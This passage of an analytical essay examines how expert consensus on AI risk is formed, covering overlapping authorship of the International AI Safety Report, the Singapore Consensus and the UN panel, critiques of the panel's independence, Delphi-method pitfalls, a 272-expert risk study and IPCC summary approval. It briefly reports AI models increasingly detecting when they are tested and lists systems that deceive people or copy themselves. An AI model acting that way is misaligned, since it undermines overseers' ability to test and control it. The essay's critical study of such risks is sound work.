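Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, also reports that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules for the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it, and richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The founding resolution therefore left the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs to write the procedures. They had about four months between their first meeting and their first report, and most of the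 panel's meetings were online.

The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities for making AI safer. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, explain that a committee of eight experts drafted it by combining research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* with 13 other agendas, some of them from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The organisers sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of comments. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe much the same process for the second edition, with participants from 13 countries.

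Starting from existing agendas lets a hundred people finish a long document in a few weeks, but it also favours ideas that well-funded organisations have already written down. A participant who thinks a whole line of research is misguided has to argue for removing it from the draft, in front of colleagues who may work on it.

### The same people on several panels

Many of the same people worked on these documents.

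| Person | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Andrew Yao | Senior adviser | No listed role | Steering committee |
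| Sören Mindermann | Scientific adviser to the Chair (planning phase) | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
| Stephen Casper | Writing group | Writing coordinator | Lead writer |
| Kwan Yee Ng | Writing group | Contributor | Writing coordinator |
| Stephen Clare | Lead writer | No listed role | Contributor |

All eight members of Singapore's 2025 planning committee also served on the 14-member steering committee in 2026. Two of the three lead writers in 2026 had also worked on that year's *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio has a leading role in every entry in the table and also co-chairs the UN panel.

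This limits how far one document can confirm another, though it doesn't make any of them wrong. Clemen and Winkler's formula for dependent sources gives a rough idea of how much confirmation is lost. If the errors in three reports have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 independent reports, and if the correlation is 0.8, they are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but shared leaders and sources both increase it.

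Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to detect when they are being tested, which makes safety tests less trustworthy. Casper and Mindermann make the same point and list better tests as a priority. The Singapore draft drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, so these are not two independent findings. Framing can also carry over from one report to another. The 2026 safety report opens with an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel identified a nearly identical "evidence challenge". The same person was in charge of both groups, which may explain the similarity, although perhaps any sensible group would have noticed the problem.

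The organisers have never claimed that these documents are separate confirmations, so the fault lies with people who cite them side by side as if they were independent. Casper and Mindermann call the Singapore document a complement to the safety report. Pouget and colleagues recommended that international AI assessments share some advisers and staff to avoid duplicating work, though they warned against too much entanglement.

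The 2026 contributors to the Singapore process include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, who took part as individuals. Their participation is some evidence that the priorities don't simply serve one country or company. It is weaker evidence that the priorities are correct, since people who rejected the whole approach would have had little reason to attend.

### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

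A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned whether the panel had shown itself to be independent. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) ask how independent the panel is of both industry and governments. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

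Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel disclosed little about its funding beyond the funders' names. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, supported the work. The report gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of individual members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they find it awkward that a body which warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a technology fortune.

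Tucker and colleagues also ask how governments might influence the text. Governments appoint the panel's members, and the panel has to finish its reports in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting whose dates it doesn't control. The researchers couldn't tell whether the panel sets its own agenda, or whether governments filter its findings as they do when they approve the climate panel's summaries line by line. They also think the panel smoothed over its members' disagreements.

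Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the evidence is harder to answer. The panel warns about developers who test their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do depend heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. Tucker and colleagues give benchmark scores and forecasts of how fast AI agents are improving as examples. There is often no other evidence to use, but the panel could still have explained how much it discounted developers' figures, which Tucker and colleagues say it didn't do.

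They also object that the report puts the most advanced systems and catastrophic risk first and treats the inequalities and everyday harms of existing AI more thinly. They note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Xinhua lists seven subject areas in the report, including human rights, child safety and the economy, so the panel covered a wide range and the dispute is about emphasis. Putting catastrophic risk first may well be right, because a rare disaster can outweigh many common harms. But without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, an outsider can't tell whether it weighed the alternatives or followed its members' interests. The thin treatment of everyday harms is worse because the *International AI Safety Report* had narrowed its scope five months earlier, partly in the expectation that the UN panel would cover the wider harms.

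Tucker and colleagues' last objection is that the panel dwelt on the weaknesses of largely untested governance frameworks when it could have built on rules already in force, such as the European Union's AI Act and China's regulations on algorithms. They fear that governments will improvise if they believe existing rules are useless. Their example is a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for 18 days, until officials reversed it.

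The UN had addressed some of these concerns before the critique appeared. According to its FAQ, members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The disclaimer in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) also gives the panel full discretion over its content. These provisions largely answer the question about governments editing the text. The question about money remains mostly open, because members can disclose their interests to the UN without the public seeing them, and the FAQ doesn't explain what happens to a member who has a conflict.

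The role of UN staff is also unclear. Oweke reports that member states didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence over AI. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat. The FAQ says the secretariat provides logistical, administrative and "other substantive support" at the panel's request. As the NIH conferences showed, staff can have a good deal of influence without writing any of the conclusions.

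The argument moved from missing information to specific ties in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. These links don't prove that anyone changed the findings. But if the panel had published its members' interests in July, readers could have judged the links without waiting for a journalist to find them.

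### Other ways to run an AI panel

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Publish the method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching decisions, including how much agreement counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, the evidence that people submit, and the panel's replies to expert comments.
3. Set out competing views where members disagree, with standard terms for confidence.
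4. Publish every member's interests and every donor's terms, and set up a committee that can make members step aside.
5. Pool the funding so that no government pays for a particular report, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The fourth idea goes further than the climate panel's practice, in which members disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN panel still has time to adopt some of these ideas, since the United Nations (2026) describes the July report as initial work ahead of a first comprehensive report in 2027.

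In 2024, before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues proposed a different structure. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically independent and acceptable to every government, so there should be two. The UN would produce a broad report every few years and involve governments closely, while independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrow annual report on advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel might lose the political benefit of UN membership without adding much on AI risks. The General Assembly chose something close to a purely scientific panel. Scientists now lead two annual reports, and the same person chairs one and co-chairs the other.

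Bommasani would give the job of forming consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. A conference that size is far more open than a panel of 40, and NeurIPS already manages conflicts of interest when it reviews papers. But it depends heavily on money from AI companies, which Bommasani acknowledges is a concern. Bommasani also argues that parallel attempts to form a consensus can do harm because they split the field. That makes sense if the aim is to give governments one clear message, but groups that are truly independent are more useful for finding out whether the message is true.

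An AI panel could also use a jury like the NIH's, made up of statisticians, engineers from other industries, doctors and lawyers, with AI researchers appearing only as witnesses. Such a panel would be slower to understand the technology and easier for a fluent expert to mislead. But Bengio and his critics would have to answer each other's evidence in public, and none of them would write the verdict. The NIH's experience suggests that someone other than the sponsor should write the questions, and that the panel should have much more than one night to write its draft.

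Governments could also copy the British experiment by giving the same questions and evidence to several small panels, varying the mix of professions, and comparing the answers before publishing any. If a panel of security engineers and a panel of AI researchers disagreed about attacks on hospitals, ministers would learn how much their advice depended on whom they had asked. The British groups that met had about 11 members each, so the cost needn't be high. It would be harder to find enough people who understand the most advanced systems and haven't already worked on the same reports.

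## Delphi studies: anonymous rounds, feedback and manufactured agreement

A Delphi study collects a group's opinion without a meeting. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) sought the "most reliable opinion consensus" that experts could give. According to Khodyakov (2023), people often use the result as a substitute for empirical evidence where none exists. Much of AI risk lacks such evidence. Since nobody can yet check the experts' answers, it matters a great deal whether the rounds help them think or merely push them to agree.

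### How the rounds work

Committees tend to follow whoever talks most. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, cites research that found no significant link between a person's influence over a group and their competence on the question. To counter this, RAND made the answers anonymous. Each expert fills in a written questionnaire alone, usually with numbers (such as the year by which a technology will exist), and nobody on the panel learns who gave which answer.

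Committees also spend time on irrelevant and repetitive talk, which Dalkey called noise. In a Delphi study, all communication goes through the organisers. After each round, they send everyone a summary, typically the median answer and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, and ask whether they want to revise their own answers. In later rounds, people whose answers lie outside that range have to give reasons. The organisers summarise the reasons, collect counter-arguments and send those round too. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a sequence of four questionnaires.

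Finally, committees have to produce a single answer, which puts pressure on their members to compromise. Delphi panellists don't need to compromise, because the organisers can take the median of the last round however far apart the answers are. Dalkey thought a spread of opinion at the end was normal and didn't try to reach unanimity. Many later studies, including most medical ones, do seek agreement and set a threshold for it, which brings back some of the pressure RAND was trying to remove.

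The rule about giving reasons also adds some pressure to agree. Only outliers have to explain themselves, so the easiest way to avoid writing a justification is to move towards the middle. A lone expert with good evidence may think a justification worth writing, but may be too busy to write it.

### Whether the answers improve

RAND tested the method on questions with known answers. In the experiments reported in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), researchers asked students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses.

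One experiment divided ten graduate students into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by anonymous questionnaire and ten by structured discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions 7 times, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Dalkey's earlier paper, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the median of the students' private guesses before any discussion would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached after it. This is evidence against relying on committees. But the questionnaire groups were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth, so more rounds are not always better. Dalkey thought the students might have been tired, or might have used up their relevant information by round two, after which their answers drifted.

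Dalkey also reports an experiment by Robert Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indicators. The Delphi groups did better on 13 of them than groups that could work however they liked, which did better on 2. When the Delphi groups then met to discuss a few of the indicators, most of those forecasts got worse, whereas the other groups' forecasts mostly improved with discussion.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental literature in 1999 and found that Delphi groups usually did better than ordinary discussion groups or a simple average of people's first answers, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments relied on students and general-knowledge questions, as RAND's did, so they only indirectly support using Delphi with experts to assess dangers that nobody has seen before.

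### Learning or conforming

In RAND's experiments, one round of feedback moved the answers a long way towards the middle but made the group median only slightly more accurate. Agreement was also a poor guide to whether a group was right. Across questions, the correlation between the spread of the answers and the size of the group's error was 0.26, which Dalkey called "not high enough to be interesting". When he averaged over many questions, wider disagreement did go with larger errors. But the errors were bigger than random scatter around the truth would produce, so the students also shared a bias, which is another case of correlated judgement.

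A panel can easily converge without learning anything. Suppose five experts put the chance of some event at 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent. After seeing the median, 10, each moves halfway towards it, to 6, 7.5, 10, 20 and 35. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 58 points to 29, and the organisers could truthfully report growing agreement. The median is unchanged, but the mean has fallen from 21.4 to 15.7 per cent, so organisers who publish means would report a lower risk without any new evidence about it.

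Dalkey saw three possible causes of convergence: social pressure, rethinking the problem, and information from the feedback. RAND tried to separate them by putting 20 questions to 23 people who received feedback and 11 who received none and weren't reminded of their first answers. The groups converged by similar amounts on all but two questions, and second answers were just as accurate without feedback. Much of the apparent effect of feedback may therefore come from asking people twice.

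Feedback did make some difference. On all 20 questions, the middle half of the second answers from people who received feedback fell inside the middle half of their first answers. Without feedback, this happened on only 13. The groups were small, but the result suggests feedback kept people within the range they had seen, without making them more accurate.

In RAND's 1968 experiments, how far people moved their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median. If better-informed people keep their answers while others change theirs, the group can move towards the truth. Sharing reasons may help with this. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people who saw others' reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts than people who saw only statistics, but the changes they did make tended to be for the better.

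RAND published the harshest attack on the method itself, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which drew on about 150 studies and compared conventional Delphi with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman criticised vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and unsystematic ways of choosing experts, and found considerable evidence that in many cases the opinions of experts and laypeople gave indistinguishable results. Sackman calls the outcome "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and recommends that companies and governments drop conventional Delphi until experiments show it to be scientifically tenable.

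That recommendation went too far. Sackman conceded that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven", and he didn't systematically compare the method with its rivals. A poor questionnaire may still be better than a poor committee, and Rowe and Wright's review suggests that it often is. But their review doesn't refute the charge about suggestion, because a method can make answers slightly better and also much more alike.

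### What counts as agreement

Even if the ratings are sincere, someone has to decide how much agreement amounts to consensus. In a 2014 review of published Delphi studies, Ivan Diamond and colleagues found that many claimed consensus without having set a numerical threshold in advance. Organisers who set the threshold after seeing the ratings can choose whether to report consensus.

A consensus rule set beforehand can still be reported inconsistently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They consulted Diamond's review when choosing their consensus rule, but their paper contains three versions of the rule. In the methods section, a question with a five-point scale reaches consensus if at least 90 per cent of ratings are within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent are exactly on it.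 In the supplement, the second threshold is 50 per cent. The captions of the supplementary charts mention only the first condition.

The difference can decide the outcome. In a hypothetical example, three panels of 20 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to AI-assisted attacks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), and each panel's median is 4. The last column applies a simpler rule, with a threshold in the range that many medical researchers accept.

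| Ratings | 90% within one point of the median | Also over 50% on the median | Also over 60% on the median | At least 75% choose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 3s, thirteen 4s, five 5s | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| Four 3s, eleven 4s, five 5s | Consensus | Consensus | No consensus | Consensus |
| Seven 3s, seven 4s, six 5s | Consensus | No consensus | No consensus | No consensus |

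The second panel has a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section. The third is split almost evenly between moderate, high and extreme vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues say their rule should exclude a split like this, but it counts as consensus under the version in the captions. They have published their data, so anyone can recount with a different rule.

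The ends of a scale also affect how many ratings reach consensus. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how vulnerable AI users, developers and other groups are. They found consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, which may be true, but the scale explains part of the pattern. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the ratings must be 5, whereas ratings with a median of 3 can spread in both directions.

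### Whether a second panel would agree

Researchers at RAND and UCLA developed a method related to Delphi for judging when a medical procedure is worth doing. The organisers review the research and write a long list of cases, each describing a patient's symptoms, history and test results. A panel of about nine doctors privately rates the procedure for every case from 1 to 9, where 1 means the expected harm greatly outweighs the benefit and 9 means the reverse. The doctors then meet, see how the ratings are spread, discuss the differences and rate the cases again in private.

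The procedure is rated appropriate if the median is 7 to 9 and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, provided that the panel isn't badly split. Everything else is rated uncertain. The meeting brings back the risk that a forceful member will dominate, but it lets doctors discover that they have understood a case differently. Because "uncertain" is an acceptable result, the panel has less reason to force agreement.

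In 1998 Paul Shekelle and colleagues tested whether the method was reproducible by giving the same cases to separate panels, some judging hysterectomies and others judging procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. The panels agreed on most cases, the heart panels more often than the hysterectomy panels. But once the researchers allowed for chance, the panels agreed only moderately on which procedures were inappropriate. They agreed more closely on which heart procedures were necessary. When the researchers applied the panels' judgments to real patients, the share of procedures judged inappropriate varied a good deal from panel to panel. The researchers concluded that the method could be useful for comparing populations but shouldn't by itself direct the care of an individual patient.

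Two panels can agree on most cases and still be unreliable on the ones that matter. Suppose each panel rejects 10 operations out of 100, and 5 of the rejected operations are the same. The panels agree on 90 cases, the 5 both reject and the 85 both accept, but each panel accepts half of what the other rejects. If each had rejected 10 cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. Two panels on AI risk could likewise agree on a long list of risks, most of them easy to judge, and disagree on the few that a government most needs to know about.

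Larger panels give more reproducible answers. Dalkey drew pairs of groups at random from RAND's experimental answers and found that the median answers of larger groups matched more closely. But both groups in a pair came from the same pool of students. Dalkey warned that small advisory groups are probably never random samples of the available experts, so two real panels could differ more than their size would suggest.

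### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi's median gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The organisers add questions from the same field whose answers they know or will soon learn. For each question, experts give a middle estimate and a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the answer about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only 9 times is badly overconfident and may get no weight, however distinguished they are. Narrow ranges also earn credit, since otherwise an expert could score well by making every range very wide.

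The weights can change the answer considerably. In the imaginary power-grid panel, six experts put the chance of a shutdown at 2 per cent and six put it at 30 per cent, so the average with equal weights is 16 per cent. That figure would fall to 9 per cent if the first six had earned three-quarters of the weight, and rise to 23 per cent if the other six had.

In studies by Cooke and others, performance weights have usually done better than equal weights, although the advantage is smaller on test questions that the researchers held back when calculating the weights. For AI, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. Experts could forecast the number of AI-assisted cyberattacks next year, or the results of the next round of safety tests, but the best of them might still be bad at judging an unprecedented catastrophe. Such questions would still help identify experts who are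 wildly overconfident about next year and are therefore unlikely to be good guides to 2030.

### The 272-expert study of AI risks

The 2026 study didn't test its experts this way. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting contest, specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did.

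The researchers wrote to people in their own database, asked those people to nominate colleagues, let experts volunteer through a public form, and recruited through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20 per cent) completed the survey. Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, one that develops the most advanced systems.

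The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79 per cent) completed all of them. Losing a fifth of a panel over three long questionnaires isn't surprising, but it matters who left. If people who thought the risks were exaggerated also found the exercise less worthwhile, their departure would have looked like convergence.

Members rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, except in a final question about their top concerns. The study is therefore closer to 24 overlapping panels than to one panel of 272. The largest had 163 members, for the risk that people can't understand how AI systems reach decisions, and the smallest had 34, for environmental harm. Dalkey generally found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own competence and their accuracy, though the more confident subgroups did slightly better. Saeri and colleagues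 accept that members may have been especially concerned about their own subjects.

#### What the experts had to estimate

For each risk under each of two scenarios, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their current practices but add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, and they recognise that experts may have imagined different policies. Members did not have to estimate how likely either scenario was, so neither set of figures is a straightforward forecast.

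Harm counted as catastrophic if it included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable in one of eight other areas, such as global democratic collapse. The category therefore covers very different events. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. At the other end, one expert considering discrimination by AI systems wrote about costs of $20 billion a year, which would reach $100 billion in five years. Biased hiring, insurance and lending decisions might thus add up to the same level of harm as a pandemic.

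The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" includes systems that can deceive people, help develop weapons or copy themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean probability of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
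| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, the mean was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 per cent for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). It did not fall below 5 per cent for any risk. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group, so its place among the five is less certain.

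The intervals roughly show how much each mean might vary if the researchers sampled similar experts again. They don't show how far the mean is from the truth, or how a differently recruited panel would answer. The interval for false information runs from below 10 per cent to well above it, and Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10 per cent. The count of 18 is therefore less certain than it appears.

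The experts never estimated the overall chance of a catastrophe, and readers can't calculate it by adding the risks together, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. Treating the categories as eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, but MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns readers against combining the figures.

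#### How much they agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied their consensus rule to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, but not to the probabilities of catastrophe. They argue that such thresholds don't suit answers in which people spread points over several levels. This is reasonable, but it means the study's best-known numbers are averages, which don't show whether the experts agreed. If 80 experts said 5 per cent and 20 said 87.5 per cent, for example, the mean would be 21.5 per cent, which is the study's figure for dangerous capabilities.

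The real answers may have been less lopsided than that, but Saeri and colleagues do report that members "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones). Yet the experts' average severity scores cluster around the middle of the scale. A reader who sees only the averages would miss the disagreement about the worst outcomes, which is probably the more important finding for most governments.

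The answers about top concerns were also scattered. Each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks. The most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, so even the top choice was only about twice as popular as it would have been by chance.

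Public summaries tend to omit these qualifications. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But according to a heading on the team's web page about the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes. The heading is easier to quote than the sentence below it, which attributes the judgement to the experts.

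#### Whether the rounds changed anything

Saeri and colleagues describe Delphi as a way to build consensus and to tell stable agreement from premature convergence. Their article reports the final answers but gives no figures for how much people changed their answers between rounds, so a reader can't tell from the article alone whether three rounds produced a different result than a single survey would have.

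In later rounds, the questionnaire came filled in with each expert's earlier answers to save them work, which probably made it easy to leave a rating unchanged without reconsidering it. The supplement shows feedback on vulnerability from both the second and third rounds, but its example of severity feedback comes only from the third. The probabilities may therefore have had only one round of revision after feedback.

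Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and could read the comments in full. If Rowe and Wright's result about reasons holds here, this is better than showing them only a median. A summary written with help from a language model appeared above the comments. For AI misalignment, the summary began with experts who expected serious harm and put those who thought the risk implausible near the end. It reported the disagreement, but someone who read only the opening would have seen one side of it. RAND's organisers also had to choose what to put first, and using a language model doesn't remove that choice.

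The panel also overlaps with the groups behind other AI statements. Saeri and colleagues list 188 authors, many of whom took part as experts. The listed authors include Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, who also worked on the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus. Anonymous rounds don't remove that overlap, so agreement between the study and those documents is only partly independent.

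The study is still more informative than a signed statement. It reports probabilities for separate risks over a fixed period and gives other researchers the data to challenge its conclusions. It is good evidence that many specialists who agreed to take part thought large-scale harm from AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but much weaker evidence that the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities is close to 21.5 per cent. A future study could test how much of the panel's agreement came from the method by withholding feedback from a randomly chosen half of the experts and comparing their final answers with everyone else's, much as RAND did with 11 people in the 1960s.

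## What government approval does to a scientific summary

Delphi panelists answer anonymously, but the IPCC finishes its reports face to face. Delegates from about a hundred governments go through the Summary for Policymakers with its authors, sentence by sentence, until nobody objects. Critics say politicians water down the science in these sessions, while defenders say the sessions make the text clearer and harder for governments to disown. Researchers can check some of these claims by comparing the scientists' draft with the approved text.

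### From first draft to gavel

Governments approve the report's outline, nominate its authors and comment on drafts long before the final meeting. The scientists who chair the working group choose a small team to write the summary, usually two authors from each chapter. Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that 14 countries supplied 60 per cent of the authors on these teams in the last two assessment cycles. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34 per cent.

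The team condenses more than a thousand pages into about thirty. Experts and governments comment on the draft, the team revises it, and governments comment again. The team then has roughly two weeks to answer the last comments before the approval session, which is usually scheduled to last five days.

At the session, the chair opens a sentence for discussion and staff project it on a screen. Delegates ask questions or propose other wording, and the authors judge whether each proposal is consistent with the full report. When the authors are satisfied and no delegate objects, the chair brings down the gavel to approve the sentence. If they can't agree, the chair sends the authors and the objecting delegations away to work out acceptable wording, either in an informal huddle or in a contact group, a side meeting that can last for days.

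According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, delegates can agree on a version of a disputed sentence, delete it, or record their disagreement in a footnote or the minutes. Few want their country named in a footnote, so if time runs out, the sentence will probably be deleted, which is the outcome that its opponents wanted.

Governments approve only the summary line by line. They accept the full report and its longer Technical Summary as a whole. After that, the IPCC allows changes to these two documents only for minor editing or to keep them consistent with the approved summary.

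Governments also have a good deal of influence through their written comments. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) traced what happened to 3,646 comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, which covers cutting emissions. Authors changed the text in response to 31 per cent of the comments and deleted something in response to 8 per cent. The United States and Germany, which had many authors on the report, each succeeded 37 per cent of the time. Crippa and Bayer suspect that authors favour governments that can help their careers, though countries with many climate scientists may also send better comments. They found no favouritism in an experiment that randomly varied the commenting government's nationality, but they attribute that result to the simplified setting.

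### Four forms of dilution

Negotiators can remove content from a text by deleting a statement, making it vaguer, adding qualifications or narrowing its scope. The table applies each change to an imaginary draft sentence, "AI agents can break into most hospital networks without human help", and gives a climate example. The first three climate examples come from the approval of the 2014 mitigation summary in Berlin, recorded in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014). The last comes from Hughes's account of the 2022 approval.

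| Form | The imaginary sentence afterwards | Climate example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No sentence | At China's suggestion, delegates cut a warning that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded" |
| Vaguer wording | "AI agents can affect hospital security" | A statement that emissions grew faster in 2000–2010 than in any of the three decades before became "larger absolute decadal increases toward the end of this period" |
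| Added qualification | "AI agents can break into most hospital networks without human help, although the evidence is limited" | A sentence about future scenarios gained the words "but uncertainties and model limitations exist" |
| Narrower scope | "AI agents can break into hospital networks that run outdated software" | Saudi Arabia asked seven times to add "unabated", which would limit claims about fossil fuels to those burned without measures such as carbon capture |

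Weakening a sentence doesn't always make it worse. The Berlin draft stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750 had come in the last 40 years, about 1,100 billion tonnes out of 2,000. China questioned the confidence level because data on land use are so uncertain, and delegates settled on "about half" without the tonnages. The draft's own figures work out at 55 per cent, so "about half" is fair. Delegates also weakened the statement about faster growth, but the summary still gave the annual growth rates, 2.2 per cent in 2000–2010 against 1.3 per cent in 1970–2000. Comparing single sentences can therefore make the summary look more diluted than it is as a whole.

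The deleted warning about higher temperatures is a more serious loss, because a minister can't tell from the temperature range alone that the outcome could lie above it. The authors had already widened the range to show more of the uncertainty, which may be why nobody fought for the warning.

### What the word counts can show

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts for the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. Every approved text was longer than its draft, by between 17 and 53 per cent. This growth doesn't rule out dilution, because added qualifications can weaken a summary while making it longer.

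Mach and colleagues classified all 886 revisions to one summary, on the impacts of climate change, of which 598 came before the plenary session and 288 during it. The earlier revisions mostly improved clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while those made in the plenary focused more on policy relevance and extra examples. Mach and colleagues take this as a sign that approval adds value. The split is limited evidence about political influence, though, because the summary's authors made the earlier revisions while answering governments' written comments, so the timing of a change doesn't show who wanted it. Changes to how heavily the text qualified a claim made up about 5 per cent of the recorded purposes, and the published totals don't separate claims that became stronger from claims that became weaker.

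Christopher Field had co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and he, Katharine Mach and Michael Mastrandrea had all edited its report. That gave them rare knowledge of why each change was made, but also a stake in the answer, because they were judging a process they had helped to run. Patrick Freeman, who wasn't one of the report's editors, checked the classification, and the team published its list of revisions so that others could repeat the classification.

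Their counts for politically sensitive passages are more revealing than the totals.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis Report box on the climate treaty's objective | 156 | 0 |

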